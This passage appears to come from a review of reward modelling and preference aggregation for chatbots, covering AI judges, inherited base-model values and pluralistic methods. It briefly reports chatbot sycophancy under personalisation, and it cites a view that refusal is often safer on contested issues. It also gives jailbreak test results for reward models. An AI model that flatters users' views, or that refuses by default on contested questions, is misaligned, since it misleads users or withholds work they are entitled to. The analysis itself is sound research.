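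Hollender and Kraiczy also suggest treating written principles, rather than human raters, as the voters. When there are many raters, they rarely all agree on a comparison, so a rule that can violate unanimity may seldom do so in practice. With two principles, helpfulness and harmlessness, unanimity is common, and a violation gives the higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more harmful. This applies to rubrics because a weighted sum of named criteria is a linear reward. A developer who fits a rubric's weights to comparisons should check for pairs in which the lower-scoring response is better on every desirable criterion.

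Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out a gap in leximax Copeland. It needs some set of weights that respects every unanimous preference, and if there is none, it returns nothing. Ge and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each rater's ranking comes from a linear reward, which a developer can't test without collecting full rankings. (Nasipuri and colleagues also report an incorrect value in the 2024 proof, but say that correcting it leaves the theorem intact.)

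Their own method adds an adjustment to each response's linear score, using the smallest total adjustment that satisfies the axioms. If majority preferences form a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, the method drops enough of these preferences to break it. The adjustments don't apply to new responses, so a second version also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong.

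Nasipuri and colleagues tested the methods on data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people ranked four machine-written statements on a deliberation topic. Each trial used 500 groups, with each statement represented by 768 features. A linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences, compared with 0.4% and 1.7% for the linear part of the new method. The violations therefore occur with real data as well as in theory. But the comparison favours the new method, which trains directly on the preferences that the test counts, while Bradley–Terry fitting aims to match vote shares. The researchers also fitted and tested the models on the same rankings, so the results don't show how either model would treat new statements.

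### From theorems to large reward models

A large reward model doesn't meet the assumptions of either set of theorems. Developers usually train the whole network, so its features change during training and the linear results don't apply directly, though they do apply if the developer trains only the last layer.

The Borda theorem assumes that the model can give each response any score, independently of the others, which is closer to the truth for a large network. It also assumes that raters have compared all the responses to a prompt many times, but in most preference datasets a prompt appears with one pair of responses and a single label. The network has to generalise from other prompts, so a response's score depends on comparisons of text that the network represents as similar. The network's ranking of responses to any one prompt may therefore differ from the Borda ranking.

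Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a simulation in which each option was a number between 0 and 1, and the learned scores closely matched the Borda count but differed from average satisfaction. They also trained language-model-based reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They tested each model on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the one trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the one trained on both.

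The combined model's result shows that pooling labels from two standards produces a score that follows neither. It doesn't show that the network used the Borda count, since other ways of averaging would also give a score between the two standards. Researchers could test this more directly by collecting many raters' full rankings of several responses to each prompt, choosing prompts where the Borda count, the majority and the average disagree about the winner, and seeing which winner the trained model scores highest.

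Whatever the type of model, anonymous comparisons can't in general reveal which response would satisfy people most on average, and a larger network can't recover information missing from the labels. The order of A and B can also depend on how often raters saw C. A developer can check this by removing the refusals from the training data, refitting the reward model and seeing whether the order changes.

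## Values that come from the base model and from AI judges

Preference labels cover only a small part of the text that a reward model will have to score. For the rest, the score depends on how the network represents language. Developers usually start from a base model, already trained to predict text in an enormous collection of documents, and adjust it to fit the labels. The reward model can therefore favour a value that no rater expressed.

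Suppose every label compares a clear answer with a muddled one, on topics such as cooking. One base model happens to represent text about personal choice as slightly more like clear writing than other text is, and another does the same for text about family. Reward models built on these two base models can fit the labels equally well, but the first might score an argument for legalising assisted dying 0.2 higher than an equally clear balanced answer. As with a tilted proxy, training a chatbot on that reward model with a weak penalty could amplify this small gap until the chatbot almost always argues for legalisation.

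### Freedom and love

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, asked ten open reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary (128,000 or 256,000, depending on the model) as an answer. One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", while the Llama-based model gave its highest to "freedom".

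Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this was a general pattern. They asked ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They then compared how highly each model ranked words from a dictionary that psychologists had validated, which covers two dimensions of value, agency and communion. Agency is concern with achieving individual goals, as in "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion is concern with forming and keeping relationships, as in "love", "family" and "friendship".

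When asked about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The reversal is important because a model that simply gave certain words high scores would rank them highly for either question. The Llama-based models' preference for agency is only relative, however, since both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring words. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

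Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of the base model from the effect of size. The researchers therefore looked at the Gemma and Llama language models before they became reward models, and found the same difference in the probabilities they gave to the words.

They also asked what reward would turn one language model into the other. Training to the best balance of score and penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so the calculation can run backwards. If p is the probability that Gemma gives a word and q is the probability that Llama gives it, the implied reward depends on log q − log p. Very rare words can make this difference huge, so the researchers weighted it by how often the two models would use the word:

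implied score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

Of all the words scored for the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" had the highest implied score and "Love" the lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap usually grew with model size.

### How far more labels help

The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing before it closed. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to mitigate it.

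That figure is not a safe general target. A third base model, Qwen, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma, and its gap from the other two persisted after training on 100,000 comparisons. The gap was also large between two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, although their developers had used a method designed to preserve more of the base model. Christian and colleagues tested only two dimensions of value in these runs, and others may need more data.

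Even if the gap closed, that would show only that the two reward models had come to agree. The researchers did not measure how the raters themselves would balance agency against communion, so both models could settle on a balance that few raters share.

The study also didn't test answers to moral questions. A reward model that favours "freedom" might score response A, which argues for legalising assisted dying, above B, the balanced answer, but a ranking of single words can't show that it would. The results do make it more plausible that the left-leaning scores Fulay and colleagues found after training only on facts came from associations in their base model, Pythia, that survived the training.

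The base model can influence a chatbot in two ways. The reward model inherits some of the base model's preferences, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the chatbot close to where it began. If a developer builds the reward model and the chatbot from the same base, the two effects may well push in the same direction.

Labels can also create a value that nobody intended. In the 2025 study by Christian and colleagues, one Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" almost the lowest score in its vocabulary, close to the scores of computer code fragments. The researchers suggest that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe responses that raters reject. A rater may reject an insult to defend the people it targets, but the reward model can learn to penalise the word for those people.

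### Whose opinions a reward model matches

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the American public. She used 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. The reward model scored each answer option, and she converted the scores into shares that add up to 1, giving each option e^score divided by the total for all the options. She then compared these shares with the shares of a group's members who had chosen each option:

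alignment = average over questions of (1 − distance / largest possible distance)

The distance measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match the other. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match.

The choice of reward model had the largest effect on the alignment figures, but the order of the groups was fairly consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The models aligned best with people from the American South with less formal education, and poorly with some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

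The alignment measure may explain part of the unequal ranks. A reward model that scored all the options equally would still fit some groups better than others. On a four-point scale, its alignment would be 0.9 with a group that split 10, 40, 40 and 10%, but 0.5 with a group that all chose the same end. People with strong political views probably cluster nearer the ends, so such a model would fit them badly. Elle interprets the unequal ranks as evidence of bias, but a control with equal scores would show how much of the pattern remains after accounting for this effect.

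The stereotype tests avoid this problem because the answers have labels. One example describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. One model, Beaver, never gave that kind of answer the top score anywhere in the dataset. A second test offers a stereotype, its opposite and an irrelevant sentence. UltraRM preferred stereotypes for every demographic group on this test, although it had done well on the first. Several other models chose all three options almost equally often, including the irrelevant sentence, which looks more like a lack of ability than prejudice.

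Elle ran these models in 2024, and all are now old. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 27 reward models and found a similar inconsistency. Of the five it examined in depth, the model that showed the least bias on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another. A developer who checks only one benchmark could easily choose the wrong model.

Elle tested whether a prompt could correct the mismatch by adding a first-person description of someone from the target group, an instruction to answer as a member of that group, and a survey question with an answer that identified the group. The effects were small (0.06 to 0.15, where 0.1 is conventionally small), and most models fitted the group better without the addition. These prompts made two models more likely to reward stereotypes and one less likely.

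One likely reason is that these reward models learned to score responses rather than to adopt a point of view. An added instruction may raise or lower all the options' scores together, leaving the ranking unchanged. Newer reward models might follow such instructions better, but the developer would still have to decide whose point of view to request.

### Labels from an AI judge

A developer can also replace human raters with a language model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares two responses using a written list of principles, and its choices replace human labels for harmlessness. Other developers ask a model which response is better without giving it a list. In both cases, developers can fit a reward model to the AI judge's choices as they would to a person's.

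On some tasks, AI labels work about as well as human labels. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which an off-the-shelf model's labels led to similar performance on summaries and on helpful and harmless dialogue. People mostly agree on what makes a good summary, so this result is weak evidence about how well AI labels work on contested questions such as assisted dying. The same paper cites a finding that AI judges of harmfulness can do little better than chance on material from testers who try to provoke harmful answers.

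Suppose the judge's only principle is "Choose the response that shows more respect for human dignity". Supporters of assisted dying say that it lets people die with dignity, and opponents say that it denies the dignity of people who are ill or disabled. Because both sides appeal to dignity, the judge can't use the principle to choose between responses A and B without settling part of the dispute.

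Public support for a principle doesn't help much if people have not considered such cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never thought about. It suggests that "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" might receive different levels of support, although it treats them as equivalent. (They aren't quite equivalent, since a chatbot that refuses to answer deceives nobody.)

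In a longer list of principles, repeating one can give it more weight, even if the developer never assigns weights. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the judge used one principle from the list for each comparison. Suppose the list has ten principles, each equally likely to be used, and six favour B while four favour C, the refusal. B then wins 60% of the comparisons, and the best-fitting reward gap is 0.41. If the developer adds two paraphrases of a principle that favours C, the split becomes six to six and the gap disappears.

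AI judges also interpret the same words differently. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had language models extract principles from three preference datasets and then vote on which response each principle favoured. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they chose the same response 73% of the time. A single model agreed with itself about 81% of the time, so changing the judge accounts for roughly 8 points of the disagreement, and the rest would occur even with the same judge.

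In a separate test, Clifford and colleagues kept the principles fixed and changed how the votes became a decision. A language model that read the whole list agreed with a simple majority of the votes on individual principles only 73% of the time. Filtering and rewriting the principles raised the agreement to 78%. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a list of principles doesn't settle a decision, because the judge still decides which principles take priority. The models had written the principles, and many were vague or narrow, so a careful human author might do better.

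An AI judge's interpretation of a principle comes from its training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares this with legal interpretation and argues that an abstract principle gets its meaning from how people use its words in the training data, much of which comes from the internet. If the judge is a Llama or Gemma model, the preferences that Christian and colleagues measured may affect how it interprets "dignity". The judge's training has even more influence when there are no written principles.

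Example answers also bring in values, because they show the judge what a good or balanced response looks like. In Phan and colleagues' neutrality training, Gemini wrote the left-wing and right-wing answers that defined the midpoint. A developer could publish all its principles and still set the standard mainly through examples that nobody outside the company has read.

### What is likely and what should happen

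A developer might ask an AI judge "Which response would most people prefer?" or "Which response should a chatbot give?" If the judge treats these as the same question, the developer can't tell whether its labels are predictions of public opinion or judgments about what the chatbot should say.

Bhargava and colleagues use the term normative–descriptive calibration for the ability to separate predicting what will happen from deciding what should happen. In one of their hiring scenarios, with two equally qualified candidates, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the white candidate would get the interview, citing documented discrimination, but chose the other candidate when it had to decide. GPT-5.5 treated the candidates equally in both its prediction and its decision. The main score is the rate of equal treatment in decisions minus the rate in predictions.

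Small changes in wording affected this score. The researchers removed single words from a simplified version of the prompt and tested it on 20 scenarios in each of six areas. Removing "should" hardly changed the average scores, because the prompt still described the model as the "sole decision maker". Removing "likely" lowered GPT-OSS 120B's score from 0.51 to 0.06 and moved Claude Opus 4.6 from first place to third. The largest shift was 0.46. The small sample makes the exact ranking uncertain, but deleting one word from a judge's instructions may change the question it answers.

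When the instructions required a choice, all six models also tended to pick whichever candidate came first. Since the candidates were equally qualified, the models may have used order to break ties, and order would probably matter less if one response were plainly better. But comparisons that depend on a value conflict can be close, so a developer should show the judge each pair in both orders.

### When judges agree

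Bhargava and colleagues used another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to classify the answers. They checked it against GPT-5.6 Sol on 720 of them, and the two models agreed 99.2% of the time. A human annotator, one of the researchers, agreed with the Claude judge 98.8% of the time. This is strong evidence that the judge applied the categories consistently.

Agreement on the classifications is not evidence that the categories embody the right standard. Someone who thinks it is just to favour the disadvantaged candidate could accept all 720 classifications and still reject equal treatment as the target. Similarly, high agreement between graders in tests of political neutrality is not evidence that the tests use the right standard of neutrality.

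Agreement between judges may not even show that they are accurate. Suppose two judges each misread 20% of responses. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of yes-or-no verdicts (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they learned from similar text and make the same mistakes, they agree on every verdict. A second AI judge is therefore a weaker check than a second judge with a different background.

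Making judges perfectly accurate, or adding more of them, would not settle whether a standard is legitimate, meaning that the people who must live with it had a fair say in it. Researchers often don't ask this question. The audit of 94 alignment papers found that nine in ten did not identify whose values they meant.

### What is lost without raters

AI judges cost less than human raters, as *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* notes, and they spare workers from reading abusive material. A developer can also change one principle, label the whole dataset again and see which choices changed. With human raters, this would require paying everyone a second time, and some would answer differently for unrelated reasons. AI judges' answers can also vary between runs, but a developer who keeps the same model and instructions can at least measure how much.

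Written principles, like published guidelines for raters, give critics something to dispute. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* goes further by recording the features of each response and the rules from which its label follows, so a critic can trace an objectionable label to a particular rule.

The main objection to replacing human raters with AI judges is that people lose a place to dispute the values. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* argues that AI feedback transfers discretion from people to models. It contrasts courts, where precedents develop case by case and later judges can correct them, with models, whose interpretations can spread across millions of conversations at once.

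A defender of AI judges can reply that human raters never had much power. Developers wrote the raters' instructions and could discard their labels, and a contractor who thought a rule was unjust usually couldn't change it.

Disagreement among human raters was useful even when nobody had given them authority. A 60–40 split shows the developer that the question divides people, and it keeps the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses small. If an AI judge picks the same response every time, the labels don't limit that gap, and the developer sees no sign that anyone would object.

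A developer can keep some of this information by having people label a random sample of the same comparisons without seeing the AI judge's choices. The sample should be random because a judge that overlooks a value conflict will not flag it for human review. Where people disagree but the judge consistently favors one response, the developer should publish the principle used to decide the case so that those who disagree can contest it.

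## Reward models that keep the disagreement

A developer can keep soft labels, which record the share of raters who preferred each response, and still lose information when fitting a model to them. A Bradley–Terry model can represent a split only by moving the two responses' scores closer together, whether the raters are unsure or firmly disagree with each other. The main alternatives to a single pooled score try to preserve the distinction between uncertainty and disagreement. They vary in what they need from raters and in how they choose a response.

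### Predicting a range of scores

Distributional preference learning starts from the same anonymous comparisons as ordinary reward modelling. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who also proved the Borda theorem, designed it to predict a range of scores for each response. In one version, the model outputs a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, and the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve:

P(B preferred to A) = Φ((μ_B − μ_A) / √(s_B² + s_A²))

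Here Φ(d) is the share of the area under a standard normal curve that lies to the left of d. A categorical version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two camps with nobody in between.

A developer can use the ranges to detect that raters are divided. The researchers compute r², the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each range. They tested it on the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF. With the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. With the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The method therefore detected that the combined labels mixed two standards, without using data on which standard each label followed. But a low r² doesn't identify the cause, because value conflict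 and carelessness both widen the ranges.

A developer can choose a response by ranking the candidates on a low point in each one's range, such as the 10th percentile. Suppose response A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while response B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A's 10th percentile is −1.56 and B's is 0.16, so a cautious developer picks B despite its lower mean.

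Siththaranjan and colleagues repeated their jailbreak test, this time ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores. The categorical model preferred the harmful answer 13.4% of the time, down from 32.1% when it ranked by the mean, and was no less accurate on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. The ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time, so the improvement came from ranking by the 1st percentile and not from predicting ranges alone.

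Caution is easy to defend when the request is dangerous, but on assisted dying it can give a tiny group a veto. If the model predicts a 2% chance that a response deserves the lowest possible score, the response's 1st-percentile score is that lowest score, however much everyone else likes it. The refusal, C, could then win because nobody hates it.

### Pinning down the spread

Comparisons alone leave the ranges partly undetermined. Swapping s_A and s_B in the formula doesn't change the prediction, so labels on a single pair can't show whether A or B divides people. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that even unlimited comparisons can't uniquely determine the means and standard deviations, because doubling all of them, or adding a constant to every mean, leaves the predictions unchanged.

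Their method combines soft labels with two yes-or-no labels for each response, called anchors, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold τ₁ and above a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the probability of passing each threshold, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. A response that passes them with probabilities of 84% and 50% has z values of about 1 and 0, so its mean and standard deviation are both about 1. A response with probabilities of 60% and 40% has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 2, so opinions of it are about twice as spread out.

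The researchers trained small Llama models on four datasets with several labels per comparison. A model trained on the MultiPref dataset with anchors from the AI judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the better response in 80.4% of cases on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model. On another benchmark, PPE-P, the anchored model did slightly worse, at 58.2% against 59.3%. When trained on HelpSteer3 instead, the anchored model did better than the Bradley–Terry model on both benchmarks.

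These results don't show that the model has measured human disagreement. The models without anchors weren't trained on the judge's opinions, so part of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model. Each response's anchors also came from a single AI judge or existing reward model, which can't show how much people's opinions of that response vary. To measure that variation for response A, a developer could ask many people whether it passes each threshold.

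### Matching the raters' split

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, fit an ensemble, a set of reward functions that each have their own ranking and a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of reward functions that prefer one response equals the share of raters who do. The error is

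average over pairs of (share of reward functions − share of raters)²

Suppose 70% of raters prefer B to A, and an ensemble has three reward functions with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the first two functions rank B higher and the third ranks A higher, B's share of the weight is 0.7. This matches the share of raters who prefer B, so the squared error is zero. A single reward function that ranks B higher gives B a share of 1, so its squared error is 0.09.

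The ensemble must use the same weights for every pair. If 80% of raters prefer B to C, the closest these three functions can get is 70%, a squared error of 0.01. The ensemble's average error over the two pairs is 0.005, compared with 0.065 for a single function that ranks B above both A and C.

A Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 70–30 split, by placing B's score 0.85 above A's. But if developers train a chatbot on that gap, starting from a model that gives A and B equally often and applying a weak penalty (β = 0.2) for departing from it, the chatbot gives B about 99% of the time. Training a separate chatbot on each reward function in the ensemble keeps both answers available.

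A fairly small ensemble can come close to calibration. If a developer could copy the reward functions of k randomly chosen raters, the expected error on the 70–30 pair would be 0.7 × 0.3/k, or 0.021 with ten raters. But developers can't observe raters' reward functions, and Halpern and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption, finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general. Their practical method adds models one at a time, fitting the first to the vote shares and each later one to the remaining errors, and readjusts the models' weights each time.

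On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than any single reward function could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six models. But the error depended only on which response each function ranked higher, so a soft-label Bradley–Terry model would get no credit for correctly predicting a 70% preference. The researchers tested the reward functions by having them rank sampled responses and did not train the separate chatbots.

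The functions in an ensemble don't correspond to real groups of people. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a balanced answer on assisted dying and 70% prefer one on abortion. Anywhere from 40% to 70% of raters may prefer both, and anonymous comparisons can't narrow that range. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can drop functions that disagree unusually often with the raters, with a limited loss of calibration. This could keep out extreme views, but a small religious community with consistent views might also look like an outlier.

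Once the separate chatbots exist, the developer can show their answers side by side, merge the answers into one statement, let each user pick a chatbot, or draw one at random according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested issues, a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than reproducing the population's split.

### Giving each view its share

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train one chatbot to give different responses at rates that reflect how many people rank each one first. Pairwise vote shares don't reveal those numbers, but they set upper limits on them. If 55% of raters prefer A to B, no more than 55% can rank A first. The limit u(y) for any response y is therefore its lowest vote share against any other response, and the chatbot gives y with probability u(y) divided by the sum of all the limits.

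In the three-way example from the discussion of voting rules, 55 raters rank the responses A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. The limits are 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0 for C, so the chatbot gives A 55% of the time and B 45%, the same shares as the raters' first choices. The Borda count would always pick B, and Nash learning would always pick A.

The match is worse when D, the case against legalisation, replaces the refusal. Supporters then rank A first, opponents rank D first and everyone ranks B second. The limits are 0.55 for A and 0.45 each for B and D, so the chatbot gives A 38% of the time and B and D 31% each, although nobody ranks B first. The method includes B, the balanced answer, only because the comparisons are consistent with 45% of raters ranking it first, though many people might welcome it. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee exact proportionality from pairwise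 data.

They also prove that no method can both guarantee every group some share and always give a response that beats each of the others in a majority vote. A setting lets developers trade one goal against the other. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, standard RLHF picked films that beat a random film in 78% of comparisons, but gave some people's favourites no chance of being picked. Films picked under the most proportional setting won only 60%, but every film got at least 49% of its proportional share.

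Evidence from language models is weaker. With Qwen2.5-3B and ten questions about favourite colours, the lowest share was only 9% of what proportionality required. On ordinary instructions, the method outperformed Direct Preference Optimization in two tests (14% against 13%, and 50% against 38%), but GPT-4.1 both supplied the preferences and classified the answers.

### Protecting the worst-off group

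Sharing out responses in proportion gives a 5% group only about 5% of the answers. A max-min method instead tries to raise the satisfaction of whichever group is worst off, whatever its size. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn several reward models from the labels by expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between estimating which group each set of labels belongs to and refitting each group's model. They then train the chatbot to raise the lowest group's reward. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) writes the quantity to maximize as

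min over groups g of E[r_g(x, y)] − β·KL(π, π₀)

Here r_g is group g's reward, E is the average over the trained chatbot's responses, and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a limit on how well a single reward can represent diverse preferences. They report that their method works with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, both now old. *MPO* (2025) notes that balancing competing rewards can make training unstable and that fitting several reward models takes a lot of compute.

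Shirali and colleagues' result implies that developers can't tell from comparisons which group is worst off, so they also need ratings of how acceptable each response is.

The result depends on how people are grouped as well as on their ratings. Suppose supporters of assisted dying rate B at 0.6 on average, opponents rate it at 0.5, and everyone rates C at 0.4. B wins under the max-min rule because its lowest group average, 0.5, is higher than C's. But if a tenth of the opponents are seriously ill people who rate B at 0.1, counting them as a separate group lowers B's minimum to 0.1, and C wins. The rule then protects people whose low ratings were hidden by the average, but it also lets a small group choose the answer for everyone. Whether that is fair depends on why the group objects to B.

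### Building a reward model from one person's reasons

Other methods avoid groups by giving each person their own reward model. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) builds each model from a conversation with the user. The user comments on a few examples of an agent's behaviour. A language model suggests features the user seems to care about, along with others to consider, and the user accepts or rejects them. The user then answers a question about the example whose classification is most uncertain. Without any further training, a language model uses the whole conversation to predict whether this user would approve of new behaviour.

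In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples in a simulated orchard behaved "respectfully". The method predicted their judgements with 68% accuracy (adjusted for the unequal numbers of positive and negative judgements), compared with 59% for a similar system without the suggestions. A small neural network trained on everyone's labels got 48%, no better than guessing. Participants used 12 features between them to define respect, and only two of them used the same set.

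In a second study, nine people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The conversation again improved accuracy, from 53% to 65%. But a network trained on 30 labels from one person reached 79%, and one trained on everyone's labels reached 77%. So conversations of about 16 to 18 minutes were useful when people disagreed and labels were scarce, but ordinary labels worked better when people agreed more and had time to provide them.

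All the participants came from one university, and the system ran on GPT-3.5, so newer models may do better. The system may also have helped to create the values it was meant to discover. Some participants changed their definition of respect after reading its suggestions. Since participants labelled the test examples after the conversation, part of the system's accuracy may reflect its influence on them. Blair and colleagues regard reflection as a normal part of forming a preference. On assisted dying, though, the suggestions would need careful checking, because a system that keeps mentioning autonomy may push people towards supporting legalisation.

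### Steering with a written profile

Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to give an existing reward model a description of the user. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests how well this works. It combines 18 sets of values, taken from answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences to make 288 imaginary users. GPT-4o wrote pairs of responses that differed in values, style or both. Over 165,888 comparisons, six models had to pick the response each user would prefer.

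The best model's accuracy rose from 42% without a profile to about 75% with a full one, which included around 200 statements about values. With only the relevant facts, accuracy was above 99%. The gap suggests that models struggle to find the relevant part of a profile, but the 99% figure is partly due to selection, because the researchers had kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given just those facts.

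When a user's values favoured one response and their style preferences favoured the other, the models followed style more often, by an average margin of 33 percentage points. This persisted when the profile contained equal numbers of statements about values and style. Without a profile, the models leaned towards secular values, such as treating God as unimportant. A religious user could therefore get a warmly worded answer that still assumes a secular outlook.

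The six models, which included GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer current, so newer models may score higher. A more lasting problem is that the scoring can penalize a model for choosing a balanced response over one that agrees with the user. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that, on abortion, the response they count as wrong for a user may just be the more neutral one. A high score shows that a reward model can identify which response fits a user's profile, but it doesn't show that a chatbot should give that response.

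### Gaming, privacy and data

Keeping disagreement in the model can give people new reasons to misreport their views. Under a max-min rule, a group gains influence by exaggerating its dissatisfaction. Under a low-percentile rule, a small organised group could block response A by rejecting it in every comparison. Kim and colleagues' method limits this: a group that makes up 20% of raters can never use lying to raise the probability of its favourite response above 60%, though that is still three times its share. In the film test, lying raised the probability of a group's favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard RLHF, 1.2 points under Nash learning and less than 0.1 points at one setting of the proportional method. People have little reason to misreport their views to a model that affects only the answers they receive, but the incentive returns if the developer later pools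 those models.

The methods also differ in how much personal information they require. Calibrated ensembles and the proportional method can work with anonymous vote shares. An individual model requires a record of one person's reasons, and a profile like those in EValueSteer could reveal someone's religion and their views on abortion and homosexuality. Ghate and colleagues recommend asking for explicit permission and letting users inspect and delete their profiles. Max-min training requires either records of group membership or enough labels to infer it.

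Anonymous methods collect less personal information but need several raters for each comparison. If the true split is 70–30, four raters have a 25% chance of all agreeing (0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴), which would make the dispute look like a consensus. The human datasets that Halpern and colleagues used averaged between 3.5 and 7.6 raters per comparison. This sampling error tends to cancel out when a model learns from thousands of pairs, but it makes any single vote share unreliable. A developer who wants to know how people divide on assisted dying needs many more raters for that question.

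### One response for everyone

Even with better information about disagreement, a developer still needs a rule for choosing a response. Suppose 70% of people prefer B and 30% prefer A, and the developer somehow knows how satisfied each group would be with each response on a scale from 0 to 1. The majority rates B at 0.9 and A at 0.4, and the minority rates A at 0.6 and B at 0.2. The table shows the results of four rules.

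| Rule | Response given | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Best for the worst-off | A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Random draw in proportion | B 70% of the time, A 30% | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Each user decides | B or A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

B has the higher average, but the worst-off people do better under A. A random draw sometimes reflects the minority's view, but in this example it leaves the minority only a little better off than B does. It also means two people who ask the same question may get opposite answers for no reason that either could discover. This is acceptable for story ideas, where variety is useful, but harder to justify for advice about a serious illness.

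Even when a system shows several answers together, someone still has to decide which ones to show, in what order and at what length. Merging them into one balanced statement requires similar decisions, and maximum equal approval is one rule for making them.

When each user decides, everyone in the table gets what they like best. This makes personalisation attractive, but the table shows only the reader's satisfaction with the answer.

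### Where personalisation works

Personalisation suits matters of taste, such as length, tone and reading level. Giving one person short answers doesn't stop someone else from getting long ones. There is also a case for adapting some answers about values. A Catholic whose father is dying may want help thinking through the Church's teaching, and a chatbot that always answered from a secular default would serve them badly. Without personalisation, everyone gets the default, which also favours some values.

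The case for personalised reward models is much weaker when an answer affects someone else. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write to his ill mother and urge her to choose assisted dying. A reward model fitted to his values might score a persuasive letter highly, but his mother, who has the most to lose, had no part in building that model. The same problem arises in Blair and colleagues' crash study. A model of an individual passenger can predict whom that passenger would want the car to spare, but the pedestrians have not agreed to let the passenger decide. Personalisation also cannot settle a decision that applies to everyone at once, such as whether a forum removes a post.

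Personalisation can also harm the user. A chatbot that learns that a user supports assisted dying can sycophantically repeat that view back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short user profile increased inappropriate agreement, which suggests that the risk is real. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small, partly to avoid the echo chambers that extreme personalisation could create. Ghate and colleagues warn that the techniques that fit answers to users' values could also push users towards an ideology.

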